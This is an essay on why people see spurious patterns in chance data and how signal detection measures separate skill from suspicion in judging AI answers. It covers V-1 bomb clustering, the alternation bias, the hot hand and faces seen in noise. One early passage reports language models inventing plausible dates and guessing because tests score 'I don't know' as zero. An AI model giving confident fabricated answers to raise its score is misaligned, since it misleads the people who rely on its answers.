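# Why people see patterns in noise, and what makes them better judges of AI output

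## What a spurious pattern is and how scepticism is measured

Much of what people know depends on their ability to pick out regularities in what they see, hear and read. The same ability also leads them to see spurious patterns, such as streaks in coin tosses, faces in clouds and causes in coincidences. In 1958 the psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia for the abnormal sense of meaning he described in early schizophrenia. The word now also covers the ordinary tendency to see connections between unrelated things. AI chatbots have added a related problem. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to produce text, and their answers can be fluent but false. Readers who take fluency as a sign of truth will accept many of the false answers.

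Scepticism, the obvious remedy for both errors, can mean either the skill of telling sound claims from unsound ones or a general readiness to reject claims. Psychologists have long had a way to measure the two separately.

### Spurious patterns and false answers

Suppose a commuter's train runs late on half of all working days, and it has run late on each of the last five Mondays. The commuter concludes that something about Mondays delays it. A chance model describes what the data would look like if only chance were at work, which here means tossing a fair coin for every working day. Under that model, the probability of five late Mondays in a row is 1 in 32. But five late Tuesdays would have struck the commuter just as much, and the probability that at least one of the five weekdays shows such a run is about 1 in 7, so the late Mondays are weaker evidence of a Monday effect than the 1 in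 32 figure suggests.

If the coin describes the railway correctly, the run of late Mondays is a spurious pattern, meaning a regularity that appears in the data but does not reflect the process that produced them. The trains really were late, but it would be a mistake to expect a late train next Monday more than on any other day. Comparing the record with a chance model shows only how often a similar record would turn up if Mondays were no different from other days. It cannot rule out a real Monday effect, since the railway may well run short of staff after the weekend.

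False AI answers arise differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) begins its explanation with the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Grammar and spelling recur throughout that text, so the model gets them right. A birthday follows no pattern, but the words "was born on" still call for a date, so the model supplies a plausible one. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once,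 a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text contained no errors.

Later training removes many of these falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues say the rest survive largely because the usual tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. Readers can't tell a wrong date from a right one just by looking at it.

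### The four outcomes of judging an answer

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the reader accepts or rejects it. In signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, the signal is the thing to be detected, which here is an error in the answer.

| | Reader rejects the answer | Reader accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Hit: the reader catches the error | Miss: over-reliance |
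| Answer is right | False alarm: under-reliance | Correct acceptance |

Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present, but the phrase can be confusing when applied to AI answers. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both terms describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and note that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. A survey of how much people trust chatbots therefore measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

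Discernment is accepting correct claims and rejecting incorrect ones. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance similarly, but also requires people to act on the difference they notice between correct and incorrect claims. Someone who rejects every claim never over-relies but has no discernment.

The harm each error does depends on the base rate, the share of cases of a given kind. For AI output, the most important base rate is the share of answers that are wrong. It varies with the system, the subject and the difficulty of the question, and users seldom know it.

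### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory grew out of research on the limits of the senses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI output. The theory assumes that each answer looks more or less suspicious to the reader. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reader sets a cut-off for suspicion and rejects any answer above it.

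Let H be the share of wrong answers that the reader rejects, and F the share of right answers that the reader rejects. Two numbers then describe the reader:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average wrong answer and the average right answer on the reader's scale of suspicion. When d′ is 0, the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reader needs before rejecting an answer. It is 0 when the cut-off lies midway between the two averages, positive when the reader needs more evidence than that, and negative when the reader needs less. Better discernment raises d′, while a change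 in c alone means only that the reader has become more or less willing to reject answers.

A hypothetical reviewer rejects 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After someone warns the reviewer that the AI makes mistakes, those figures rise to 70% and 22%. The reviewer now catches more errors but is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 before the warning and 0.52 + 0.77 = 1.29 after it. Only the criterion has changed, from 0.64 to 0.12. Whether that helps depends on what share of the answers are wrong.

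| Mistakes per 100 answers | 20 answers wrong | 50 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 misses + 8 false alarms = 18 | 25 misses + 5 false alarms = 30 |
| After the warning | 6 misses + 17.6 false alarms ≈ 24 | 15 misses + 11 false alarms = 26 |
| Accepting everything | 20 | 50 |

With 20 wrong answers in 100, the warning raises the number of mistakes by about a third, and the reviewer would do better to accept everything unread. With 50 wrong answers, the same warning reduces mistakes. It makes no difference to the total when 37.5% of answers are wrong. A real gain in sensitivity would reduce mistakes at either base rate. If the reviewer learned to reject 70% of wrong answers while still rejecting only 10% of right ones, d′ would rise to 1.8, and mistakes would fall to 14 with 20 wrong answers and to 20 with 50.

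If the aim is to make the fewest mistakes, the best criterion for a given sensitivity is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, divided by d′. For this reviewer it is about 1.07 when 20% of answers are wrong and 0 when half are. The reviewer was already rather too suspicious of the reliable system before the warning, and the warning moved the criterion further from its best value.

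This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but they are often not equally serious. Accepting a wrong drug dose may harm a patient, while checking a correct one only takes a minute. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people who work with automatic classifiers, defines the best criterion as the one that maximizes the expected payoff. In the example with 20 wrong answers, the warning is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Greater suspicion can therefore be sensible even when it doesn't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

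Experimental evidence suggests that people move their criterion when they learn the base rate. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* describes two studies, with 43 and 39 participants, in which people reported faint touches knowing whether a touch was likely or unlikely. In both studies the criterion was 0.21 lower when a touch was likely. Detecting touches in a laboratory differs from reading a chatbot's answer, but the result gives some reason to expect that learning an AI system's error rate will change how readily people object, even if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

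### What the two numbers can and cannot show

A study that reports only how many errors people caught cannot separate skill from suspicion. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about vigilance research, in which people watch for rare events over long periods and catch fewer as time passes. The decline may reflect a loss of sensitivity, meaning that they see less well, or a stricter criterion, meaning that they are more reluctant to respond. False alarms help to distinguish the two, because a loss of sensitivity raises them and a stricter criterion lowers them. But when people make almost no false alarms from the start, the rate can barely fall, and the two explanations look the same.

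Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because they make z infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a reader who rejects none of 20 right answers gets an F of 0.5/21, or 2.4%, instead of zero. With so few answers, the correction noticeably changes d′, so small differences between small tests deserve little weight. A person's d′ is also not a fixed trait, since the same reader will score higher on crude errors than on subtle ones.

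*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive application of these measures to AI advice so far. It reanalysed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Put into the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.) People were suspicious enough, but they were poor at telling wrong advice from right.

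The remedy also differed between tasks. People working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, so accepting more advice would have helped even if their skill had not improved. People and the AI each classified book reviews correctly as positive or negative well over 80% of the time, and the criterion was already close to neutral, so what needed improving was sensitivity.

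Calibration is a separate measure of how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. The idea applies to both AI systems and their users. Calibration does not guarantee discernment, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A reader who knows that 80% of a chatbot's answers are right can be perfectly calibrated by stating 80% confidence in every answer, without being able to tell which ones are right.

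### Why over-reliance on chatbots is hard to measure

All of this requires researchers to know when a person has relied on the AI. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that reliance cannot be inferred when the person already held that answer. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice. They can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, they can compute the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the way people move towards the AI's answer. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

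Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these measures fail for LLMs. People refine a request over many turns, so there may be no point at which their independent judgement can be compared with finished advice. The output is often a long text that is partly right, and a user may adopt its structure, reject one claim and miss an error in another. For advice on a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer. Even when the final result is easy to score, it reveals little about how the person reached it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that outcome measures cannot distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

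Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replacements that include the amount of AI text that survives into the user's final draft, records of whether users open the sources, and the outcome for the user, measured weeks later if necessary. For the outcome measure, they define over-reliance as relying on the LLM and not achieving the desired outcome, which would wrongly include a person who followed sound advice and had bad luck. They also concede that evidence of over-reliance on LLMs in everyday use is still thin, which they attribute partly to the lack of valid measures. That is plausible, but it also means nobody can say with much confidence how common the problem is.

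Controlled studies with planted errors avoid several of these difficulties, because the experimenter decides which answers are wrong and can count H and F directly. But the experimenter also decides how many answers are wrong, and that share may be far from what participants meet with their own chatbot. A criterion that scores well in a test where half the answers are false can produce more mistakes with a system that is usually right, as the reviewer's did after the warning.

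## Why random sequences look patterned

The commuter with the late Mondays went wrong partly because a fair coin produces runs more often than most people expect. Psychologists have two main explanations for this kind of mistake. One is that people misunderstand chance and expect even a small random sample to look balanced and irregular. The other is that telling chance from bias is so hard statistically that even a perfect reasoner would often get it wrong. Both can be true, and experiments give some idea of how much each contributes.

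### How much clustering chance produces

According to Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, Germany launched 10,386 V-1 flying bombs at Britain in 1944 and 1945, most of them aimed at London. Some people claimed that the bombs fell in clusters, and in 1946 the actuary R. D. Clarke published a test of the claim. He divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each, 537 in all. Clarke wrote of flying bombs, and *The flying bomb and the actuary*, a replication of his analysis, uses V-1 data, though some retellings say the weapon was the later V-2 rocket.

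Clarke's chance model was that every bomb was equally likely to land in any of the squares, wherever the others had landed. The average is then m = 537/576, or 0.932 hits per square, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a square receives exactly k hits:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For k = 0 this is 0.394, so chance alone should leave about 227 of the 576 squares untouched. The table lists the remaining predictions beside the actual counts, which come from the worked exercise *Poisson Distribution*.

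| Hits in a square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares expected by chance | 226.7 | 211.4 | 98.5 | 30.6 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Squares observed | 229 | 211 | 93 | 35 | 7 | 1 |

The one square in the last column must have taken seven hits, since the total is 537. The mathematician William Feller, who used the example in his textbook, called the fit "surprisingly good". A chi-squared test on these figures gives 1.17 with four degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a worse fit about 88% of the time.

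A Londoner whose square had taken four bombs, while a neighbouring one had taken none, could easily have suspected that the Germans were aiming at it. But 43 squares took three or more hits, close to the 39 or so that chance predicts. Clarke chose the area because the average density of hits hardly varied within it, so his result does not show that the bombs fell evenly over London as a whole. The test could also have missed a slight tendency to cluster.

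A fair coin flipped 100 times has about an 81% chance of landing on the same side at least six times in a row, so such a run is no reason to suspect the coin is biased.

### The alternation bias and the gambler's fallacy

The best-known version of the first explanation comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Randomness in binary sequences* (Reimers, 2017) describes their 1972 study, in which they asked people about families with six children in a hypothetical city. People thought far fewer families would have the exact birth order BGBBBB (B for boy, G for girl) than GBGBBG. They also thought BBBGGG was less common than GBGBBG, although both contain three boys and three girls. If boys and girls are equally likely, every exact order has the same probability, 1 in 64.

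Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge a sequence by how well it represents the process behind it. A coin gives equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so people expect every short stretch to be roughly balanced too. Every short stretch can be balanced only if the sequence switches often between heads and tails.

A fair coin switches faces on half of all flips. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues report in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* that people find sequences most random when they switch about 60% or 70% of the time. Psychologists call this the alternation bias. Long runs are much rarer at these higher rates. The probability of a run of six or more in 100 flips is 81% for a fair coin, about 46% at a switch rate of 60%, and about 15% at 70%. A person who expects random sequences to switch this often will find the output of a fair coin suspiciously streaky.

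The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. After five reds, a roulette player may bet on black because it is "due", but earlier spins don't affect the next one, so the odds are the same as before.

People also switch too often when they produce sequences themselves. In 1937 a radio programme run by the Zenith corporation asked listeners to write down sequences of five symbols that a group of psychics was supposedly transmitting. What the psychics sent had no systematic effect on what listeners wrote, so the 20,099 responses effectively show what people think a random sequence looks like. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, fitted the responses with a model in which each new symbol tends to even out the tallies over the last one or more places. The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the frequencies of the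 different sequences, and it implied a switch rate of 0.6. But they had to leave out the perfectly alternating sequence, which the model predicted would be common and listeners mostly avoided, evidently because people want a random sequence to be irregular as well as balanced.

### Why a fair coin is hard to confirm

People who call eight heads in a row less random than a specific mixed sequence of eight flips may not be confused about probability. A fair coin has a 1 in 256 chance of producing either sequence, but a coin biased toward heads is much more likely than a fair one to produce eight heads, so eight heads is evidence of bias. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that people are judging this kind of evidence when they judge randomness.

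Williams and Griffiths used the same idea in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?* (2013) to explain why people detect randomness poorly. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and asks whether it is fair. Under the first hypothesis, h₀, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. Under the second, h₁, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Statisticians call these hypotheses nested because h₀ is a special case of h₁.

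If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten flips has probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. If the coin lands heads with probability p, a sequence with k heads has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(10−k). Since p is unknown under h₁, the calculation averages this over all values of p:

P(sequence | h₁) = ∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(10−k) dp = k! (10 − k)! / 11!

The log likelihood ratio (LLR) is the natural logarithm of P(sequence | h₁) divided by P(sequence | h₀). It is positive when the flips favour bias and negative when they favour a fair coin. For five heads in ten flips, the integral is 1/2772, so the LLR is ln(1024/2772), or −1.0. For ten heads, the integral is 1/11, so the LLR is ln(1024/11), or 4.5.

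| Heads in ten flips | LLR | What the flips favour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.0 | fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 4 or 6 | −0.8 | fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 or 7 | −0.3 | fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.7 | bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 1 or 9 | 2.2 | bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 0 or 10 | 4.5 | bias, 93 to 1 |

Ten flips can therefore give strong evidence of bias but never strong evidence of fairness. Even five heads and five tails favour a fair coin by less than 3 to 1, because coins that land heads 45% or 55% of the time produce that split almost as often. The evidence for fairness grows slowly with more flips. Exactly 50 heads in 100 flips favours a fair coin by only about 8 to 1. Ten heads in a row favour bias by 93 to 1, and reaching the same odds for a fair coin would take an exactly even split over roughly 13,600 flips.

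Evidence distinguishes two hypotheses much better when neither includes the other. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. A perfect reasoner who sees ten flips can tell which about 90% of the time. If the question is instead whether the coin is fair or biased, with both equally likely beforehand, the same reasoner would be right only about 72% of the time.

This explains why people make many mistakes, but not why they so often see patterns that aren't there. The perfect reasoner, who answers "biased" only when the LLR is above zero, would raise a false alarm on 11% of the fair coins and miss 45% of the biased ones. People who see too many patterns must also have a lower criterion for answering "biased". If the reasoner answered "biased" whenever there were three or fewer heads, or seven or more, misses would fall to 27% but false alarms would rise to 34%. Williams and Griffiths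 suggest that a low criterion may be sensible in ordinary life, where finding a real regularity is often very valuable and a false alarm may do little harm.

### Testing the two explanations

If people do badly because the evidence is weak, they should do just as badly on a problem that has nothing to do with randomness but offers equally weak evidence. Williams and Griffiths built their experiments around this prediction. In the first, 120 students in three groups each judged 50 sequences of 40 flips:

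- One group decided whether each coin was fair or biased.
- Another decided whether it landed heads 30% or 70% of the time.
- The "matched" group answered the 30-or-70 question, but on sequences that Williams and Griffiths had picked to give evidence only as strong as the fair-or-biased group had.

An answer counted as correct if it named the coin that the evidence favoured. Students who answered the ordinary 30-or-70 question were much more accurate than those who had to judge whether a coin was fair or biased. But the matched group did slightly worse than the fair-or-biased group, though not significantly. Across the 50 sequences, the share of the fair-or-biased group who answered "biased" had a correlation of 0.94 with the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to bias.

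That last result suggests another source of false alarms. When the evidence makes bias 30% likely, a perfect reasoner always answers "fair", but about 30% of the students answered "biased". If people matched these probabilities exactly on ten-flip sequences, they would call 37% of fair coins biased, while a perfect reasoner would call 11% biased. Williams and Griffiths note that the match may arise because people set different criteria or perceive the evidence imprecisely.

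The second experiment separated the effect of nested hypotheses from that of randomness, using five groups of 40 participants. Two groups had to distinguish a fair coin from either a coin that landed heads 80% of the time or a coin with any bias. Two more had to distinguish a coin that landed heads 40% of the time from either a 70% coin or a coin with any bias. Accuracy was clearly lower when the alternative could have any bias, but whether a fair coin was involved made no detectable difference. The fifth group chose between the fair coin and the 80% coin on sequences matched for weak evidence, and did as badly as the group that had to consider every possible bias.

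These two experiments could reveal little about the alternation bias, because only the number of heads mattered, not the order of the flips. The third experiment dealt with order. Each sequence had ten heads and ten tails, and 120 students judged either whether it came from a "random" or a "non-random" process, or whether the coin tended to repeat or to switch. Williams and Griffiths had to build the alternation bias into their model by assuming that people expect non-random coins to repeat more often than they switch. With that assumption, the result was the same as before. Judging randomness was harder than telling a repeating coin from a switching one, and the difference disappeared once the evidence was equally weak. Williams and Griffiths then refitted the size of the bias, repeated the experiment with 80 new students, and got the same result.

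The experiments make a good case that weak evidence causes many of the errors. They don't rule out a role for misconceptions, and Williams and Griffiths don't claim otherwise. A comparison between groups of 40 can miss a moderate difference, so the matched and fair-or-biased groups may not have been equally accurate, even though the difference between them was not significant.

The analysis also suggests making the alternative more specific, because a small sample can seldom confidently rule out the possibility that something is going on. Five heads in ten flips favour a fair coin over one with some unknown bias by only 2.7 to 1, but they favour it over a coin that lands heads 80% of the time by more than 9 to 1.

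### People can see randomness better than they can name it

Weak evidence cannot explain mistakes people make when the evidence is strong. Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014), in *Perception and Identification of Random Events*, showed students grids of 3,600 green and blue dots. The colours were random in one half of each grid, while in the other half the colour switched from one dot to the next at a set rate, ranging from never to always. Twenty students had to say whether the boundary between the halves ran vertically or horizontally, and nobody mentioned randomness to them. Another 20 saw the halves with a gap between them and had to say which was random.

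The students found the boundary 87.4% of the time but picked the random half only 75.4% of the time. A computer program that measured the switch rates scored 97% and 98% on the two tasks, so picking the random half was not harder in principle. The students showed the alternation bias only when they had to label a half "random". When the non-random half switched 56% of the time, they found the boundary more often than chance but picked the correct half as random only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. Each half contained 1,800 dots, enough to put a 56% switch rate about five standard deviations from what chance would give. The students had plenty of evidence but misread it in a consistent direction, as the first explanation predicts.

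A second experiment used lines that rotated in small steps, clockwise or anticlockwise. Accuracy was lower, but students were again better at telling the two kinds of movement apart (71.6%) than at saying which was random (57.1%). At a switch rate of 58%, they chose the random lines only 20% of the time.

In a follow-up with the grids, Zhao and colleagues told some participants after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback made no difference to how well participants found the boundary, but those who had to name the random half became about as accurate as those looking for the boundary within 510 trials. This is good evidence that the misconception can be corrected, at least for the material on which people practise. The comparison between the tasks is imperfect, because only one had a gap between the halves, and a visible edge may have helped the students looking for the boundary.

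Zhao and colleagues also tested Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold's 1997 theory about the source of the misconception, which is that people call a sequence random when they find it hard to memorise. Zhao and colleagues made grids in which one half mirrored the other across a diagonal. Participants found it harder to notice changes in these grids than in grids without the symmetry, so the theory predicts that they would judge the mirrored grids more random. In most comparisons they judged them less random, and every participant gave the symmetry as the reason. How hard a pattern is to memorise therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least when memory is measured by how well people detect changes.

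### Is the bias a mistake?

Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, argue that people's idea of chance reasonably reflects what they experience. Their argument depends on the difference between how often a pattern occurs on average and how likely it is to occur at all. In 20 coin flips, HHHH and HHHT each occur 1.06 times on average, but HHHH appears at least once in only about 47% of such sequences, compared with about 75% for HHHT.

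The difference arises because occurrences of HHHH can overlap. Five heads in a row contain it twice. HHHT can't overlap with itself, so at least four more flips must pass before it can occur again. Occurrences of HHHH therefore bunch together in a few sequences and are missing from many others. A person who can hold only about four flips in mind, and who remembers whether a pattern appeared but not how often, will correctly recall that HHHH appeared in fewer sequences than HHHT.

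In Warren and colleagues' first experiment, 12 students watched 600 random 0s and 1s in blocks of 20, then produced 600 of their own. Their sequences showed the familiar shortage of runs. 0000 and 1111 each occurred about 0.7 times per block on average, compared with the 1.06 expected by chance. But across all 16 four-digit patterns, the share of the students' blocks that contained each pattern at least once correlated at 0.97 with the share in truly random blocks.

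In a second experiment, 72 participants produced sequences before and after watching a random one. In the best-fitting model, people switched more often than they should after three identical digits in a row and otherwise chose at random. They switched after such runs about 76% of the time before watching and about 62% afterwards. Warren and colleagues conclude that the biases are "ultimately transient phenomena". That goes further than their data, because there was no comparison group that produced two sequences without watching a random one. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

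Warren and colleagues accept that people are biased by the standard of an ideal reasoner, but they think it is misleading to call the bias merely a failing. Their argument is better as an explanation of the alternation bias's origin than as a defence of the gambler's fallacy. Reimers suggests that someone who has just seen three heads could bet on tails "with some justification", because HHHT appeared in more of the sequences that person remembers. But once the three heads have fallen, HHHH and HHHT are equally likely, and a bet on tails will win half the time.

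### The hot hand

Many basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely than usual to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the belief by comparing how often players scored after a run of hits and after a run of misses. They found no difference and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. The study became a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance.

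Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo challenged that conclusion in a 2018 paper. They showed that the comparison was biased against finding a hot hand because of how it averaged over players. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show the problem. For each of the eight possible sequences, we can calculate what share of the flips right after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
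|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Of the eight possible sequences of three coin flips, six include a flip that follows a head. The share of those flips that are heads, averaged across the six sequences, is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Pooling the flips gives the expected 50%, since four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average is too low because it gives every sequence equal weight, and the heads that follow heads are concentrated in a few sequences. HHH contains two of the four but counts no more than HTT, which contains none.

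Reimers points out that this is the same clustering that makes HHHH absent from so many short sequences. In 10,000 simulated sets of 100 flips, HHHT appeared between three and nine times in 95% of the sets, while HHHH did so in only 67%. In sets of that length, the average share of heads is about 46% after three heads in a row and about 54% after three tails. Players who each took 100 shots and hit half of them by chance should therefore seem about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. If real players do equally well after both, as Gilovich and his colleagues found, that is evidence for a hot hand.

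The three psychologists compared the players with the wrong chance model, and no one corrected the error for about thirty years. The correction removes the main support for calling the hot hand an illusion, but it does not show that fans judge the effect accurately. A player's chances of scoring may rise a little after three hits, but fans expect chance to produce few long runs, so they mistake many ordinary streaks for hot ones.

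## Seeing faces and causes that are not there

A basketball fan who mistakes an ordinary streak for a hot one sees every shot correctly and misjudges only what the shots mean. When a picture is blurred or a sound is muffled, people can also misperceive the picture or sound itself. And they can see two events correctly but wrongly conclude that one caused the other. Perceiving something that isn't there and inferring a cause that isn't there are both false alarms, and some people make them more often than others.

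### Faces in pure noise

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful image, often a face, in something that contains none, such as a cloud or a slice of toast. The usual explanation is that the senses often provide poor information, so the brain uses what it already knows about the world to narrow down what a shape at dusk, for example, could be. *Measuring internal representations from behavioral and brain data* (Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, 2012) describes this role for prior knowledge as an influential proposal. Expectation helps people recognise a friend from a dim outline, but it can also make them think they see a friend when nobody is there.

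The same thing happens with sounds and writing. People report hearing music in white noise when an experimenter tells them to expect it, according to the magazine Discover. Some people have reported seeing words in photographs of the Shroud of Turin, which many Christians revere as the burial cloth of Jesus. *Seeing Inscriptions on the Shroud of Turin* points out that readers are likely to see letters in such indistinct images even when there is no writing.

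Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, tested 699 students in three experiments, two on faces and one on letters. The images consisted of dark blobs of three sizes scattered at random. In the first 80 practice trials, half the images also contained a real face or letter. The researchers then removed the faces and letters without telling the students, and showed 40 more practice images and 480 test images of pure noise, each for at most 0.6 seconds. Students reported seeing a face on 32% of test trials in one face experiment and 36% in the other, and a letter on 36% in the letter experiment. Afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some of the test images had contained a face or letter.

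Much of this probably came from expectation. In the first face experiment, the students whose data Rieth and colleagues kept had a false alarm rate of 6% at the end of the practice with real faces, 29% as soon as the faces stopped, and 39% in the test. The noise was of the same kind throughout, so it had not become more face-like. But the researchers had told students that the task would get very hard and that they should report a face about half the time. When clear faces stopped coming, students apparently started reporting vaguer ones to reach that share. The rise from 6% to 39% means that their criterion for reporting a face dropped by about 1.3 standard deviations on the scale of how face-like an image seems.

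Some of these reports may have been guesses to satisfy the instructions. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) ran a similar task with and without the suggestion that half the images contained faces. They found only weak evidence that people reported fewer faces without it. Using brain scans, members of Rieth's group had found that an area that responds strongly to real faces was also active when people reported faces in noise. But Salge and colleagues cite a later study that found activity in face-selective areas in only four of nine people, so it is unclear from the scans how often people really see a face.

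### Recovering what people were looking for

People who compared each noise image with a mental picture of a face would accept the images that happened to resemble it slightly, whereas images accepted at random would have nothing in common. The resemblance is too faint to notice in any one image, but a method called reverse correlation can reveal it. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the images a person accepted and subtracts the average of the rejected ones. Random blobs cancel out, but if the person tended to say "face" when there was a dark patch where an eye would be, that patch remains.

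In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns used the method on people looking at white noise. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile in another, and the analysis recovered images of what they had been looking for. Smith and colleagues later did the same for whole faces. Their results for five participants, reproduced on cogsci.nl, are blurred but reasonably clear outlines of faces.

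Rieth and colleagues pooled the responses of many students to the same 480 images. Dark patches near the centre led students to report seeing letters. The patches that led them to report faces were scattered, with more on the left, and formed no obvious picture. When the researchers drew an oval on every image to show where a face might be, the dark patches fell roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would go. Without the oval, people may have seen faces in many different places, or each person may have favoured a different place, and the data fit both explanations.

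An averaged image is blurred, and a researcher who hopes to find a face in it could make the same mistake as the participants. Rieth and colleagues therefore shuffled the responses among the images 5,000 times to see how strong the patches would be by chance. The real patches were stronger, which rules out chance as their source, although someone still has to judge by eye whether they look like a face. Salge and colleagues repeated the analysis without an oval and found no reliable patches. They may have had too little data, because their groups had 42 and 37 people, whereas Rieth and colleagues analysed 173 in the corresponding experiment.

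### Who sees more

Salge and colleagues suspected that people with vivid mental imagery would more easily confuse what they imagine with what they see. They asked participants to picture four scenes and rate how clear their mental images were. In the first experiment, people with more vivid imagery tended to report more false faces, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relation, and 1 means both measures rank people in the same order). The correlation fell to 0.21, with only weak evidence of a relation, when the instructions no longer suggested that half the images contained faces. It was 0.33 in a continuous stream of changing blobs and −0.08 in white noise.

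Salge and colleagues propose that people depend on imagination only when the noise is ambiguous enough. However, the analysis included only 25 people for one moving display and 23 for the other, and the plausible ranges for the two correlations overlap. In *You Don't See What I See*, Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016) gave the same imagery questionnaire to 102 students and found no relation between their scores and false alarms. These students described whatever they saw instead of searching for faces, which may explain the difference. Vivid imagery might matter most when people know what to look for.

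Partos and colleagues mainly studied schizotypy, a personality dimension that includes magical beliefs and odd sensory experiences. A high score is not a diagnosis. The students looked at degraded pictures and pure noise, and in about 9% of the images they described something detailed that wasn't there, most often a face. Students who scored higher for unusual experiences did this more often. The correlation was 0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people.

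A second experiment, with 95 other students, used a yes-or-no face task so that the researchers could calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion. Students who scored high for unusual experiences made more false alarms and had a looser criterion. They also had a lower d′, which Partos and colleagues attribute to a noisier visual system. But the looser criterion could itself explain the lower d′. The formula for d′ assumes that pictures with faces vary in how face-like they seem by as much as pictures without them. If they vary more, loosening the criterion is enough to lower d′. Another result from the same experiment gives some reason to suspect this. Half the pictures contained faces, but Partos and colleagues told one group to expect faces in 75% of them and another group to expect 50%. The group told 75% made more false alarms, had a looser criterion and had a d′ about 0.26 lower. It seems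 unlikely that the instructions made their visual systems noisier, so the looser criterion may have lowered their d′.

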